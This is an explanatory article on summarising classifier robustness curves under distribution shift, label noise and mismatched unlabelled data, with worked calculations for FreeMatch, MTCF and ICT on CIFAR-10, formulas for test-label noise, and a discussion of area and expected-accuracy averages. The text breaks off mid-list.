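# Summary measures of classifier robustness under rising distribution shift or label noise

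## The accuracy curve and three worked examples

Summary measures of robustness are numbers that describe how well a classifier keeps its accuracy as its data get worse. A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into a fixed set of classes, for example emails into spam and everything else. It learns from examples that people have already labeled with their classes. Its accuracy is the share of new examples it gets right, so an accuracy of 0.76 means 76 right answers in every hundred. Developers usually measure accuracy once, on test examples from the same source as the training examples.

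Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on, as when a model trained on sharp photographs is given foggy ones. Label noise means wrong labels in the data, and researchers usually report it as the share of labels that are wrong. In *Evaluating the classifier behavior with noisy data considering performance and robustness*, Sáez, Luengo and Herrera (2015) attribute it to data-entry errors or to labellers who had too little information. They distinguish it from damage to the inputs, such as missing values, and from unusual examples. For instance, a cat that looks like a dog is not label noise if it is labelled as a cat.

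In semi-supervised learning, which trains a model on a few labelled examples and many unlabelled ones, a mismatch between the two sets can also leave the model worse off than if it had learned from the few labels alone. The method is attractive because labels take human work and unlabelled images are nearly free. But nobody has checked those images, and as Guo, Jia and colleagues (2024) point out in *Robust Semi-Supervised Learning in Open Environments*, checking them by hand would bring back the work the method is meant to save. Images collected by keyword may include cartoons among the photographs, grey images among the coloured ones, or objects that belong to none of the classes.

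### Why one test is not enough

A classifier's accuracy at one level of shift or noise is a poor guide to its accuracy at other levels. The best-known dataset for showing this is ImageNet-C, introduced in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019). It applies 15 kinds of corruption, including blur, frost, fog and several types of visual noise, each at five severities, to the validation images of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs.

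Researchers still use it. *SwordBench* (2026), a benchmark for methods that steer how a model represents images, tested the corruptions on CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with text. Gaussian noise (random speckle) visibly lowered accuracy only from severity 3, and shot noise (the grain that comes from light itself) only from severity 4, so a test that stopped at severity 2 would have shown little harm. A test at severity 5 alone would have shown the largest drop, but the damage there often hid the object altogether, so *SwordBench* left that severity out of its main experiments.

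### The level and the curve

The remedy is to test at several levels of inconsistency and keep all the results. The level, written t, runs from 0, where the data are as expected, to 1, where they are the most shifted, noisy or mismatched data in the test. *Realistic Evaluation of Semi-Supervised Learning Algorithms in Open Environments* (Jia, Guo and colleagues, 2024) uses t for the mismatch between labelled and unlabelled data, but the same scale can be used for other problems. The five severities of ImageNet-C become 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1, with the undamaged images at 0. For label noise, t can be the share of wrong labels divided by the largest share tested. Since level 1 is only the worst condition tested, worse conditions may be possible, and level 1 may represent quite different conditions in different studies.

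Acc(t) is the accuracy at level t, and the robustness curve plots Acc(t) against t. Jia and colleagues call it the Robustness Analysis Curve. Its left end, Acc(0), is the clean accuracy. In practice the curve is drawn from a handful of points. Jia and colleagues measured accuracy at six levels, averaged three runs at each, and joined neighbouring points with straight lines.

ImageNet-C corrupts the test images, so the same trained classifier can be tested at every level and the accuracy curve describes that classifier. When the training data contain wrong labels or stray images, each level requires training a new model, so the curve describes the training method. This also takes much more compute, since six levels with three runs each require 18 training runs per method.

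### Six numbers for one curve

When two accuracy curves cross, it is not obvious which method is better, and a table of twenty methods has no room for twenty plots. Jia and colleagues proposed six measures to summarize the curve. They objected that ordinary evaluations of semi-supervised learning measured only clean accuracy, while robustness evaluations measured accuracy at only one other level of shift or noise.

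- The area under the robustness curve is the average accuracy over the whole range of levels, with every level counting the same.
- Expected accuracy is the average accuracy when each level counts in proportion to how likely it is in use.
- Worst-case accuracy is the lowest accuracy at any level tested.
- Expected variation magnitude is the total up-and-down movement of the curve.
- Variation stability is the variance of the curve's slope, so that, despite the name, a low value is the stable one.
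- The robust correlation coefficient is the Pearson correlation between accuracy and level, which comes close to −1 when accuracy falls in nearly a straight line.

The two averages and the worst case depend on how high the curve is. The other three measures depend only on how the curve changes, which may be very little even when accuracy is very low throughout. Jia and colleagues note that all six can be computed with another performance score in place of accuracy.

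The set was new in 2024, but researchers had summarised such curves before. Sáez and colleagues had reviewed measures for label noise that compare accuracy at one noise level with a clean reference. One of them, the relative loss of accuracy, divides the loss by clean accuracy, and they proposed a correction that gives more weight to clean accuracy. These measures use at most two points of the curve. An earlier approach used the whole curve. *On classifier behavior in the presence of mislabeling noise* relates the mislabelled share of the training data to expected accuracy through a sigmoid, an S-shaped function, so that a few parameters describe the curve. This assumes that cleaner data always help, so it can't describe a curve that dips and recovers.

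In their corruption benchmark, Hendrycks and Dietterich added up a classifier's error rates over five severities of each kind of corruption, then divided the total by the same total for AlexNet, an older network used as a baseline. Their main score is the average of these ratios over all 15 kinds. It is close to an area under the accuracy curve, except that it measures errors instead of correct answers, leaves out clean images, and is scaled by AlexNet's errors.

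Jia and colleagues shorten the area under the robustness curve to AUC, which in most writing on classifiers means the area under the ROC curve. The ROC curve plots the share of positive cases that a classifier catches against the share of negative cases that it wrongly flags, as the decision threshold changes, and has no axis for shift or noise. Berrar (2016) uses AUC in this older sense in *On the Noise Resilience of Ranking Measures*. The title could easily mislead someone searching for robustness measures, because the study examined how well the measures themselves withstand noise. Work on classifiers that can abstain when unsure also uses areas under curves, commonly the area under a plot of the error rate on answered cases against the share of cases answered.

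"Robustness" is ambiguous too. Hendrycks and Dietterich remarked that many papers use it for adversarial robustness alone, which is resistance to inputs that somebody has altered slightly to fool a particular classifier. Worst-case accuracy in the set of six is the accuracy at the worst level on the list and involves no such adversary.

### Three measured curves

The main tables of the 2024 benchmark give clean accuracy and the summary numbers. The accuracies at each level are more useful for calculating the measures by hand, and *Re-Evaluating the Impact of Unseen-Class Unlabeled Data on Semi-Supervised Learning Model* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2025) reports them for 15 semi-supervised methods.

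He and colleagues used CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 60,000 small colour images in ten classes, 50,000 of them for training. They treated the first five classes (aeroplanes, cars, birds, cats and deer) as seen and the last five (dogs, frogs, horses, ships and trucks) as unseen. The labelled data were 100 images from the seen classes. The unlabelled data combined a fixed number of other seen-class images with a growing number of unseen-class images. The seen-class number was fixed because removing those images would itself lower accuracy. The level is the share of the 25,000 unseen-class training images that were included, so level 0.4 means 10,000 images. The test covered only the seen classes, so random guessing would score 0.2. Each figure is the mean of three runs.

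| Method | t = 0 | t = 0.2 | t = 0.4 | t = 0.6 | t = 0.8 | t = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FreeMatch | 0.760 | 0.723 | 0.665 | 0.608 | 0.605 | 0.440 |
| MTCF | 0.772 | 0.743 | 0.731 | 0.725 | 0.716 | 0.692 |
| ICT | 0.618 | 0.619 | 0.621 | 0.621 | 0.619 | 0.621 |
| Labels alone | 0.617 | 0.617 | 0.617 | 0.617 | 0.617 | 0.617 |

He et al. also tested level 0.5, where FreeMatch scored 0.635, MTCF 0.723 and ICT 0.620. The table omits this level because evenly spaced levels keep the arithmetic simple.

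FreeMatch (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2022) trains the network on its own guesses about the unlabelled images when their confidence exceeds a threshold, which changes during training. *Learning Dynamics of Logits Debiasing for Long-Tailed Semi-Supervised Learning* (2026) explains that a low threshold early on lets in more unlabelled data and speeds up learning, while a higher one later keeps out wrong guesses. The method is vulnerable to images that belong to none of the labelled classes. If those classes are aeroplanes, cars, birds, cats and deer, any guess about a dog is wrong, but FreeMatch still trains on it if it passes the threshold. The threshold starts at one divided by the number of classes, which would be 0.2 here, so practically every guess passes at the very beginning.

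*Multi-Task Curriculum Framework for Open-Set Semi-Supervised Learning* (Yu, Ikami and colleagues, 2020) presents MTCF, a method built for this kind of mismatch. It scores each unlabelled image for how likely it is to lie outside the known classes and trains the classifier only on the images with low scores.

*Interpolation Consistency Training for Semi-Supervised Learning* (Verma, Kawaguchi and colleagues, 2019) introduces interpolation consistency training (ICT). ICT blends two unlabelled images and trains the network so that its prediction for the blend matches the same blend of its predictions for the two originals.

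The last row shows ordinary training on the 100 labelled images. This method does not use the unlabelled data, so its accuracy cannot depend on what they contain.

These examples illustrate three curve shapes and should not be used to judge the three methods. MTCF has the highest accuracy of all 15 methods at every level here, but on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with a hundred classes, He and colleagues found that its accuracy was 0.248 even with no unseen-class images, compared with 0.422 for training on labels alone.

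### Which method is the most robust?

ICT is the most robust if "robust" means that accuracy stays the same. Its highest and lowest accuracies differ by 0.003. From one end of the curve to the other, MTCF's accuracy falls by 0.080 and FreeMatch's by 0.320, the largest fall among the 15 methods. Just over half of FreeMatch's fall comes in the last step.

ICT's accuracy is steady, but it is never more than 0.004 above that of training on labels alone. He and colleagues attribute the steadiness to the blending, which they think softens the effect of the unseen classes. That does not explain why ICT gains nothing at level 0, where there are no unseen classes. In a second experiment, they held the unseen-class images fixed and varied the share of unlabelled seen-class images from none to all, and ICT's accuracy stayed between 0.618 and 0.621. This suggests that ICT learned almost nothing from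 unlabelled images of any sort in this set-up, and a method that makes no use of its unlabelled data cannot be harmed by them. Judged only by steadiness, training on labels alone is even more robust. ICT can benefit from unlabelled images in other set-ups. With 1,000 labels and all ten classes, Verma and colleagues found that it raised accuracy on CIFAR-10 from about 0.60 to about 0.85.

MTCF is more accurate than the other two methods at every level tested, and its lowest accuracy, 0.692, is 0.071 above ICT's highest. It is therefore the best choice for someone who wants correct answers however bad the data are, even though it is less steady than ICT. A paper can make MTCF look like the winner by reporting only accuracy, or ICT by reporting only steadiness.

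Clean accuracy does little to distinguish FreeMatch from MTCF. Their accuracies differ by 0.012 at level 0, which is within the spread between runs, and by 0.252 at level 1.

The choice between FreeMatch and ICT is harder because their curves cross. FreeMatch leads by 0.142 at level 0 and by 0.044 at level 0.4, but trails by 0.013 at level 0.6 and by 0.181 at level 1. A team that expects only a few stray images would do better with FreeMatch, while one that cannot rule out a large number would do better with ICT. The second team could also train on the labels alone, which is simpler and also beats FreeMatch from level 0.6 onwards. Choosing between the methods therefore requires an estimate of which levels will occur in use, as well as the accuracies.

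## Setting up the levels and holding the rest constant

Before training any models, He and colleagues chose which data to corrupt, what level 1 would represent, and what to hold constant as the level rose. Other choices would have changed the three example curves even with the same methods, so a summary number computed from the curves also depends on these choices.

### Where the inconsistency enters

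An evaluator can corrupt the test inputs, the training labels, the unlabelled training data or the test labels. The resulting plots measure different things, even though they all show accuracy against the level of corruption.

A curve measured on corrupted test images, as in ImageNet-C, describes one fixed classifier. It is the right curve for someone who already has a classifier and expects lower-quality images, but it cannot show how the same network would have performed if its training data had included such images.

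The choice of test set can make a large difference. In *The Role of Noisy Data in Improving CNN Robustness for Image Classification*, Ramírez-Agudelo, Gorea and colleagues (2026) repeatedly trained an image network on CIFAR-10, corrupting between none and all of the training images with random speckle, black and white dots or blur. They then measured the test loss, a penalty for wrong predictions. On fully corrupted test images, networks trained only on clean images had a high loss, and corrupting a tenth of the training images removed most of it. On clean test images, the loss tended to rise with the share of corrupted training images, especially under strong corruption. Readers therefore need to know which test set was used to interpret a plot of loss against corruption level.

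When the training labels are wrong, the evaluator normally tests each retrained model on correctly labelled examples. The survey *Learning from Noisy Labels with Deep Neural Networks* (2020) describes accuracy on clean, unseen examples as the typical measure, because a network that has fitted the false labels is less accurate on them. The resulting curve doesn't measure how well the classifiers would handle shifted inputs, such as foggy images.

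With mismatched unlabelled data, what a curve measures also depends on the test images. The three example curves come from tests on the seen classes only, so they show how images of dogs and ships in the training data affect the recognition of cats and cars. They cannot show how the classifier handles a picture of a dog, which it can only put into one of its five classes.

If the wrong labels are in the test set, nothing about the classifier or its inputs changes. Only the answer key gets worse.

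### Wrong labels in the test set

Wrong test labels lower measured accuracy, and under two assumptions a short calculation gives the size of the drop. Let a be the classifier's true accuracy, η (eta) the share of test labels that are wrong, and k the number of classes.

The first assumption is that label noise is symmetric. *Understanding and Utilizing Deep Neural Networks Trained with Noisy Labels* (2019) defines this as noise in which a label stays correct with probability 1 − η and changes to each of the other k − 1 classes with probability η/(k − 1). The second assumption is that label errors and classifier errors are independent, so the classifier is no more likely to fail on a mislabelled image than on any other.

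A prediction then matches the recorded label in two cases:

- The classifier is right and the label is right, which has probability a(1 − η).
- The classifier is wrong, the label is wrong, and both name the same wrong class. This has probability (1 − a) × η × 1/(k − 1).

Adding the two gives

measured accuracy = a(1 − η) + (1 − a)η/(k − 1).

Suppose a classifier has a true accuracy of 0.9 on ten classes, and a fifth of the test labels are wrong. The first term is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, and the second is 0.1 × 0.2 / 9, or about 0.002. Measured accuracy is therefore about 0.722, although true accuracy is still 0.9.

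The formula is linear in η. This classifier's measured accuracy falls from 0.9 with clean labels to 0.811, 0.722, 0.633 and 0.544 when 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% of the labels are wrong. The drop makes the classifier look fragile, and the effect is larger for more accurate classifiers. With 20% of the labels wrong, a classifier with a true accuracy of 0.9 loses 0.178, while one with a true accuracy of 0.6 loses 0.111. Random guessing among ten classes scores 0.1 at every noise rate, so it would rank first if a flat line were taken as a sign of robustness.

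Comparisons between classifiers are more reliable at a single noise rate. Under the formula, the measured accuracy gap between two classifiers is the true gap multiplied by 1 − ηk/(k − 1), which is 0.778 in the example. True accuracies of 0.90 and 0.85 become 0.722 and 0.683, which keeps their order. This holds as long as η is below (k − 1)/k, or 0.9 for ten classes, where the factor reaches zero. *Noisy Early Stopping for Noisy Labels* (2024) proves that guaranteeing the same order for any two classifiers and any data requires symmetric noise with the same rate on every input.

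Real labelling errors often break that condition, because people tend to mislabel hard images, which are also hard for the classifier. Suppose a tenth of the labels are wrong and the true accuracy is 0.9. Independent errors would give a measured accuracy of 0.811. If the wrong labels all fall on images the classifier gets wrong, measured accuracy is at least 0.9, and it reaches 1.0 if the labeller and classifier always make the same mistake.

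Splitting a noisy dataset into training and test sets leaves wrong labels in both. For a network that has learned to reproduce the noise, *Understanding and Utilizing Deep Neural Networks Trained with Noisy Labels* (2019) derives the measured test accuracy from the noise rate. Under symmetric noise with rate η and k classes, this accuracy is (1 − η)² + η²/(k − 1), or 0.644 with ten classes and a noise rate of 0.2. Such a network predicts the true class 80% of the time, so 0.2 of the apparent 0.356 loss in accuracy is real harm from training, and the other 0.156 comes from wrong test labels. The paper reports that the formula fitted published measurements and proposes using it to estimate a dataset's noise rate from test accuracy.

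If η is known and the two assumptions hold, the correction for wrong test labels can be reversed to recover a from the measured accuracy by subtracting η/(k − 1) and then dividing by 1 − ηk/(k − 1). Neither assumption is easy to check without correct labels, so it is usually better to check a test set by hand.

### What a level stands for

A level between 0 and 1 has no unit, and the quantity behind it varies from study to study.

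The simplest quantity is a share of the data, but studies define it differently. When Jia and colleagues test CIFAR-10 with missing classes, level 0.4 means that 40% of the unlabelled images come from classes without labels. In the experiment by He and colleagues, level 0.4 means 10,000 added images from unseen classes, so the contaminated share of the pool depends on how many useful images it already contains.

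Their accuracies suggest that this number was 5,000. Their second experiment varied the number of seen-class images, and its scores with a fifth of those images (5,000) almost match the scores at level 0.2 of the main experiment, which used 5,000 unseen-class images. For fourteen of the fifteen methods, the two scores agree to within 0.002, as would be expected if both experiments had used 5,000 images of each kind at that point. If so, unseen classes make up half the pool at level 0.2, two thirds at level 0.4 and five sixths at level 1. Equal steps in level then raise the unseen-class share by very unequal amounts, with most of the increase coming between levels 0 and 0.2.

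Label-noise rates can mislead in a similar way. De Farias and de Castro (2025), in *Effects of label noise on the classification of outlier observations*, describe replacing each training label, with probability φ, with a class drawn at random from all K classes. Some replacements restore the original label, so the share of wrong labels is φ(K − 1)/K. At a stated rate of 50%, 45% of the labels would be wrong with ten classes and 25% with two.

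Their results do not quite fit this description. With two classes, the procedure could make at most half the labels wrong. Yet they report a curve that is symmetric around the middle of the range, and explain it by the two labels changing places as noise increases. That requires nearly all labels to be wrong at the top of the range, so their program probably drew replacements only from the other class. Doing so produces twice as many wrong labels at the same noise rate, so a published rate is hard to interpret without knowing which version produced it.

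A level can also be the strength of the damage done to every example. Jia and colleagues use the same symbol for both kinds of scale. Level 0.4 means that every unlabelled row has lost 40% of its columns when they test missing information in tables, but that 40% of the unlabelled photographs are grey when they test missing colour. In another of their tests, the level is a rank based on distance from the class centre. They sorted the examples of each class by this distance, took labelled data from the nearer half, and took unlabelled data from successive slices of the farther half.

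Different kinds of corruption have no common unit of strength. Ramírez-Agudelo and colleagues defined mild, moderate and strong versions of each. They took the values for black and white dots from earlier work and adapted those for blur. For random speckle, they chose values in preliminary trials so that the damage looked comparable. Moderate speckle is 60% as strong as strong speckle, while moderate dots and blur are 50% as strong as their strong versions. The five severity levels of ImageNet-C were also set by hand. Placing them at 0.2, 0.4 and so on treats the step from level 1 to 2 as equal to the step from 4 to 5 by convention.

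An evaluator can measure how far the new data lie from the training data instead of setting the amount of damage. *StaDRe and StaDRo* (Akram, Ambekar and colleagues, 2022) does this for models that forecast share prices, using the Wasserstein distance, which is the area between the cumulative distributions of two sets of values. For each stretch of new prices, it records the distance from the training prices and the forecasting error, then fits a curve through the points. The user chooses the largest acceptable error, reads the corresponding distance off the curve, and treats anything farther away as outside the model's safe range.

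For Google shares, with an acceptable error of 500, the cut-off separated the stretches with acceptable errors from the rest. Errors were at most 284 inside it and at least 620 outside it. A user can compute the distance from the incoming data without knowing the right answers, and so find the current position on the curve. However, the distance does not determine the error. For JP Morgan shares, one stretch at distance 67 had an error of 7.2, while another at distance 79 had an error of 3.3. Shifts of the same size can do different amounts of harm to classifiers as well as to forecasts.

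The scale can be tied to human vision instead. In *Assessing Visually-Continuous Corruption Robustness of Neural Networks Relative to Human Performance*, Shen, Hu and colleagues (2024) increased corruption continuously from the original image until a person could see nothing of it. They collected human results for 14 kinds of corruption and proposed two measures that account for human performance. With the continuous scale, they found weaknesses that existing benchmarks had missed and a larger gap between networks and people than earlier work had indicated. They also found that some corruptions affect people in much the same way, so an evaluator may not need to test them all.

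A human scale helps most in judging whether a failure is excusable. It may help less in planning a particular use. For example, an operator who knows that about a tenth of incoming images are foggy needs a level defined by the proportion of foggy images.

### How far to go, and in what steps

The highest level needs particular care because every other level is a fraction of it. For corrupted images, a sensible limit is the point where people can no longer recognize what the image shows, since a wrong answer is then little evidence against the classifier. *SwordBench* left out severity 5 of ImageNet-C for this reason. It ran the relevant experiments at severity 4 with Gaussian noise and shot noise, the two corruptions that consistently lowered accuracy across the models tested.

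Shen and colleagues instead keep raising the level until no visual information is left. This is reasonable in their case because they compare the network with people, who also fail at the highest levels. Without a human curve for comparison, those levels mainly show every classifier's accuracy falling towards chance.

Symmetric label noise has a natural ceiling at a rate of (k − 1)/k, where k is the number of classes. At that rate, each recorded label is equally likely to be any class, so the labels carry no information. Above it, they become informative again because a recorded label is less likely than chance to be the true one. With two classes, the ceiling is 0.5, and at a rate of 1 every label is swapped, so the true labels can be recovered exactly. If a test goes past the ceiling, performance can improve again at the highest noise rates for reasons unrelated to robustness.

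A curve that stops before the highest level can hide how much a classifier degrades. He et al. criticised earlier curves in semi-supervised learning for covering only part of the range, such as 0 to 0.6, which would have missed more than half of FreeMatch's fall.

Steps that are too wide can hide damage as well. De Farias and de Castro tested an algorithm that can decline to classify an example that resembles none of the classes in the training data. In all three of their experiments, the rate at which it correctly declined dropped significantly within the first 10% of label noise and then recovered as noise increased. Levels spaced 20% apart would skip the range where this drop occurs.

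The remedy is to put more levels where the curve bends. Ramírez-Agudelo and colleagues corrupted 0, 5, 10, 15, 20, 25, 50, 75 and 100% of the training images, and most of the change came in the first 5 or 10%. A small trial run can show where the bend is. Uneven levels need care later, because relabelling or respacing the axis changes any average taken over it.

### What stays fixed while the level rises

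A curve shows the effect of the level only if nothing else that matters changes with it. He et al. found that many evaluations of semi-supervised learning break this rule in how they build the unlabelled data.

The usual design fixes the size of the unlabelled pool. To raise the level, the evaluator replaces some images from seen classes with the same number from unseen classes. The resulting drop in accuracy could come from harm done by the added images or from the loss of useful ones. Because the numbers of seen-class and unseen-class images always add up to the pool size, the accuracy curve cannot separate these two effects, however many levels or runs it includes. He and colleagues show this in a causal diagram where both kinds of image affect accuracy and a confounding link connects them. They argue that the evidence from fixed pools did not support earlier studies' conclusion that unseen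 classes damage semi-supervised learning.

They propose keeping the number of useful images constant and letting the pool grow. The table compares the two designs and a third for a hypothetical collection of 6,000 useful and 6,000 stray images. Each cell gives the number of useful images, then the number of stray ones.

| Level | Fixed pool | Fixed useful images | Largest possible pool |
|---|---|---|---|
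| 0 | 6,000 + 0 | 6,000 + 0 | 6,000 + 0 |
| 0.2 | 4,800 + 1,200 | 6,000 + 1,200 | 6,000 + 1,500 |
| 0.4 | 3,600 + 2,400 | 6,000 + 2,400 | 6,000 + 4,000 |
| 0.6 | 2,400 + 3,600 | 6,000 + 3,600 | 4,000 + 6,000 |
| 0.8 | 1,200 + 4,800 | 6,000 + 4,800 | 1,500 + 6,000 |
| 1 | 0 + 6,000 | 6,000 + 6,000 | 0 + 6,000 |

Jia and colleagues use a fixed pool for CIFAR-10, but the last column follows their rule for some of their text and table data. That rule makes the pool as large as the available examples allow while keeping the share of stray examples equal to the level. As the level rises to 0.5, the pool gains stray examples while the number of useful ones stays constant, and above 0.5 it loses useful examples while the number of stray ones stays constant. A bend in the middle of such a curve may therefore come from how the pool is built.

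In their second experiment, He and colleagues removed only seen-class images to test whether losing useful images lowers accuracy by itself. MTCF's accuracy fell from 0.772 to 0.689, about as much as it fell in the main experiment when they added all the unseen-class images. FreeMatch fell from 0.725 to 0.488, but it still scored 0.723 with a fifth of the useful images left. This makes the last step of a fixed-pool curve especially suspect, because that is where the useful images run out. The experiment shows that the confounding is real and can be large, but not how much of any earlier published fall it explains.

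Because the remedy enlarges the pool, the model sees each useful image less often if training runs for a fixed number of steps and picks unlabelled images at random. With 5,000 useful and 25,000 stray images, a random batch of 60 would contain about ten useful ones, compared with 60 at level 0. An evaluator could keep the number of useful images per batch constant, but that requires knowing which images are useful, and an ordinary user would not know this.

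He and colleagues make a case for the fixed pool in an appendix. In practice, people often work with an unlabelled set of a given size and do not know what share of it belongs to unseen classes. If a team can download only 10,000 images, a source with more stray images gives it fewer useful ones, and the fixed pool measures the combined effect of both changes. A team that already has its images and is deciding whether to add an unchecked batch, or whether to pay somebody to filter out the strays, needs the growing pool, because its useful images stay the same either way. Both curves are legitimate, but only the growing pool supports a claim that the stray images themselves do harm.

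The kind of stray image also has to stay the same across levels. At level 0.2, FreeMatch scored 0.723 with 5,000 images drawn from all five unseen classes, 0.709 with only horses, 0.610 with only frogs, and about 0.64 with handwritten digits. The gap between the mixture and the frogs is 0.113, nearly as much as FreeMatch loses between levels 0.2 and 0.6. If each level's stray images came from a different class, the curve could take almost any shape.

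The same care applies to the labelled examples, the test set, the length of training and the tuning of the method. Tuning is the easiest to overlook. Retuning at every level measures the best the method can do when the user knows how bad the data are and, if the tuning relies on clean labelled examples, has those too. Keeping the same settings at every level measures how the method performs when the user doesn't know how bad the data are. Either test is fair as long as every method gets the same treatment.

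Real data usually have several problems at once, such as stray classes, missing colour and a different camera. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that a single level cannot represent such combinations. Each problem needs its own axis, so with six levels per problem there are 36 combinations for two problems and 216 for three. Varying one problem and leaving the others at zero avoids testing every combination, but the curve cannot show whether two mild problems together do more harm than the sum of their separate effects.

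## Averaging over levels

The simplest way to reduce a robustness curve to one number is to average it, and Jia and colleagues define two averages. The first is the area under the robustness curve:

area = ∫₀¹ Acc(t) dt

Because the levels run from 0 to 1, this area is also the average height of the curve. The second is expected accuracy:

expected accuracy = ∫₀¹ P(t) Acc(t) dt

Here P(t) is a probability density that describes how likely each level is to occur in use. It is never negative and the area under it is 1, so levels with a high P(t) count for more in the average.

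If P is uniform, then P(t) = 1 everywhere and the second formula becomes the first. The area is therefore the expected accuracy for a deployment in which severe conditions are as common as mild ones. Shen and colleagues define their main robustness score this way, as the chance of a right answer when the amount of visual damage is drawn uniformly between none and total. Jia and colleagues also assume a uniform P when they average their results, and their main tables have a column for the area but none for expected accuracy.

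### Computing the area from a few points

An evaluator has accuracies at only a few levels, so the area depends on how the points are connected. If straight lines join neighbouring points, the region under each line is a trapezoid, whose area is its width times the average of its two heights. For FreeMatch's first step, from level 0 to level 0.2, the area is 0.2 × (0.760 + 0.723)/2, or about 0.148.

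The trapezoid rule adds up these pieces. When the levels are evenly spaced, each inner point belongs to two trapezoids and each end point to only one, so the end points count half:

FreeMatch's area = 0.2 × (0.760/2 + 0.723 + 0.665 + 0.608 + 0.605 + 0.440/2) = 0.640

The same sum gives 0.729 for MTCF and 0.620 for ICT. The curve for training on the labels alone is flat, so the area under it equals its accuracy, 0.617.

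The plain mean of FreeMatch's six accuracies is 0.634. This is lower than the trapezoid-rule average because the plain mean gives level 1, where FreeMatch does worst, a weight of one sixth instead of one tenth. The difference is small here, but it can change the result of a close comparison, so a paper should state which rule it used.

The choice between a plain mean and the trapezoid rule matters more when the levels are unevenly spaced. Six of the nine levels that Ramírez-Agudelo and colleagues used lie in the first quarter of the range. A plain mean would give those six levels two thirds of the weight, while the trapezoid rule would give the first quarter of the range a quarter of the weight.

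A paper may define a summary measure as an integral but compute it as an average or a sum. Sokolov, Giudici and Kolesnikov (2026), in *Confidence regions for SAFE AI compliance scores*, define an area under a curve that shows how stable a model's predictions remain as its inputs are increasingly disturbed. The compliance score they build from such curves is an equal-weight average over a grid of levels, so the end points get full weight. He et al. define global magnitude as the integral of the curve's distance from its own mean, but they compute it as a sum. Their value for FreeMatch, 0.496, is the sum of seven distances, which average about 0.071.

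Some papers use both kinds of average. *ContextShift* (Zlotnikov, Lazarovich and Ben-Shahar, 2026) tests object detectors, which find and name the objects in a picture, on images with altered backgrounds or moved objects. It reports an area for the main detection score, relative to the score on clean images, along with averages for missed objects and false alarms over the severity levels.

The straight lines between the measured points are a guess. If FreeMatch's accuracy never rises with the level, its true area could be anywhere from 0.608, if every drop comes at the start of its step, to 0.672, if every drop comes at the end. ICT's 0.620 lies inside that range, so the six points alone do not prove that FreeMatch has the larger area. The extra measurement at level 0.5 supports the straight-line estimate, since FreeMatch scored 0.635 there and the line predicts 0.637. About half of the uncertainty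 comes from the last step, so a test at level 0.9 would reduce it most. Shen and colleagues fit a smooth curve that can only fall, which removes some random variation but would also flatten a real recovery.

### Two deployments

When P covers only the tested levels, expected accuracy is a weighted sum. Suppose that one team takes its unlabelled images from a well-kept archive, and that the six levels, from mild to severe, have probabilities of 0.40, 0.30, 0.15, 0.10, 0.04 and 0.01. FreeMatch's expected accuracy is then

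0.40 × 0.760 + 0.30 × 0.723 + 0.15 × 0.665 + 0.10 × 0.608 + 0.04 × 0.605 + 0.01 × 0.440 = 0.710

ICT's score is 0.619. A second team collects images from the open web and faces the same probabilities in reverse order, so FreeMatch scores 0.552 and ICT 0.620. FreeMatch leads by 0.091 in the first deployment and trails by 0.069 in the second, and its area of 0.640 predicts neither score well.

The meaning of the average depends on where the inconsistency enters. A classifier used on foggy photographs will receive many levels of fog, so its expected accuracy is the share of photographs it classifies correctly in the long run. When the inconsistency comes from stray unlabelled images in the training pool, a team that trains only once gets the accuracy for its own pool, which could be 0.760 or 0.440 but never the average of the two. For that team, P expresses uncertainty about the pool, and it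 describes frequencies only for an organisation that trains many models on many pools.

### Where the weights come from

In software engineering, an operational profile describes how likely each input is when a program is in use. *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2021) applies this idea to classifiers. It divides the possible inputs into small cells, estimates the error rate in each cell, and weights each rate by how often inputs fall there. This is the same calculation as expected accuracy, with cells in place of levels and errors in place of correct answers.

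The weights made a large difference in their tests. In an artificial problem with points on a square, the error rate was 0.0030 when every cell counted equally and 0.0049 with the operational profile, because the errors clustered near the class boundary, where inputs were also most common. On handwritten digits, the profile lowered the estimate from 0.107 to 0.037.

Zhao and colleagues suggest building the profile from records of earlier applications, from simulations, and from experts' manual adjustments to the data. The records do not need labels, so they are much easier to collect than test data. A system already in use can estimate the profile from its own inputs, as long as a monitor also checks for sudden changes. For a pool of unlabelled images, inspecting a random sample is probably the easiest way to estimate the share of strays, and 200 images are enough for a fair estimate.

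Expert judgement can be as simple as knowing where the system will operate. Shen and colleagues give the example of classifiers for arctic areas, where heavy snow should get more weight.

The test set is usually a bad guide to P. Zhao and colleagues point out that developers tend to balance their data across categories because they want good results in all of them. Accuracy over a pooled test set is an expected accuracy in which P is the proportion of test cases at each level. The mix of cases affected scores in *AcuityBench* (2026), which tests how well models judge the urgency of medical cases. Every model's accuracy fell when the four levels of urgency had equal weight, and leaving out one source of cases moved individual scores by up to 13.5 percentage points. The ranking of the models was more stable, although one model moved five places when a set of cases from Reddit was left out.

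Even if P is mostly mild, expected accuracy in deployment can be lower than on a uniform test if the worst cases are more severe than the test's. *RobustCLEVR* (2023), a benchmark for models that separate a scene into its objects, replaced uniformly distributed severities with mostly mild ones that had a long tail of severe cases. Scores generally improved for changes in the brightness curve but got worse for lens distortion and motion blur. The paper attributes the lower scores to the tail.

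If some of those cases lie beyond level 1, the curve gives no accuracy for them. Zhao and colleagues handle a similar gap by assuming the worst possible result for cells they have not evaluated. Here, that means assuming zero accuracy beyond level 1. If 5% of use falls there and the rest follows the first team's probabilities, FreeMatch's expected accuracy is at least 0.95 × 0.710, or 0.675.

### When the weights are unknown

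A team that cannot settle on one P can try several. Expected accuracy is linear in P, so if two candidate distributions favour the same method, every mixture of them does too, and the team needs to check only the extreme candidates. If these favour different methods, it is useful to find the probability at which the choice changes. With the two deployments above, FreeMatch has the higher expected accuracy unless the probability of the severe one is above 0.57. Judging whether that probability is above 0.57 may be much easier than writing down six probabilities.

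Water planners face the same problem with future climates, and McPhail, Maier and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness Metrics*, compare the rules they use when nobody can agree on the probabilities. Applied to FreeMatch and ICT, some of these rules disagree:

- Equal weights for all scenarios favour FreeMatch, by 0.634 to 0.620.
- Hurwicz's rule takes a weighted average of the best and worst results. With half the weight on each, ICT wins by 0.620 to 0.600. FreeMatch wins only if the best case gets more than 0.56 of the weight.
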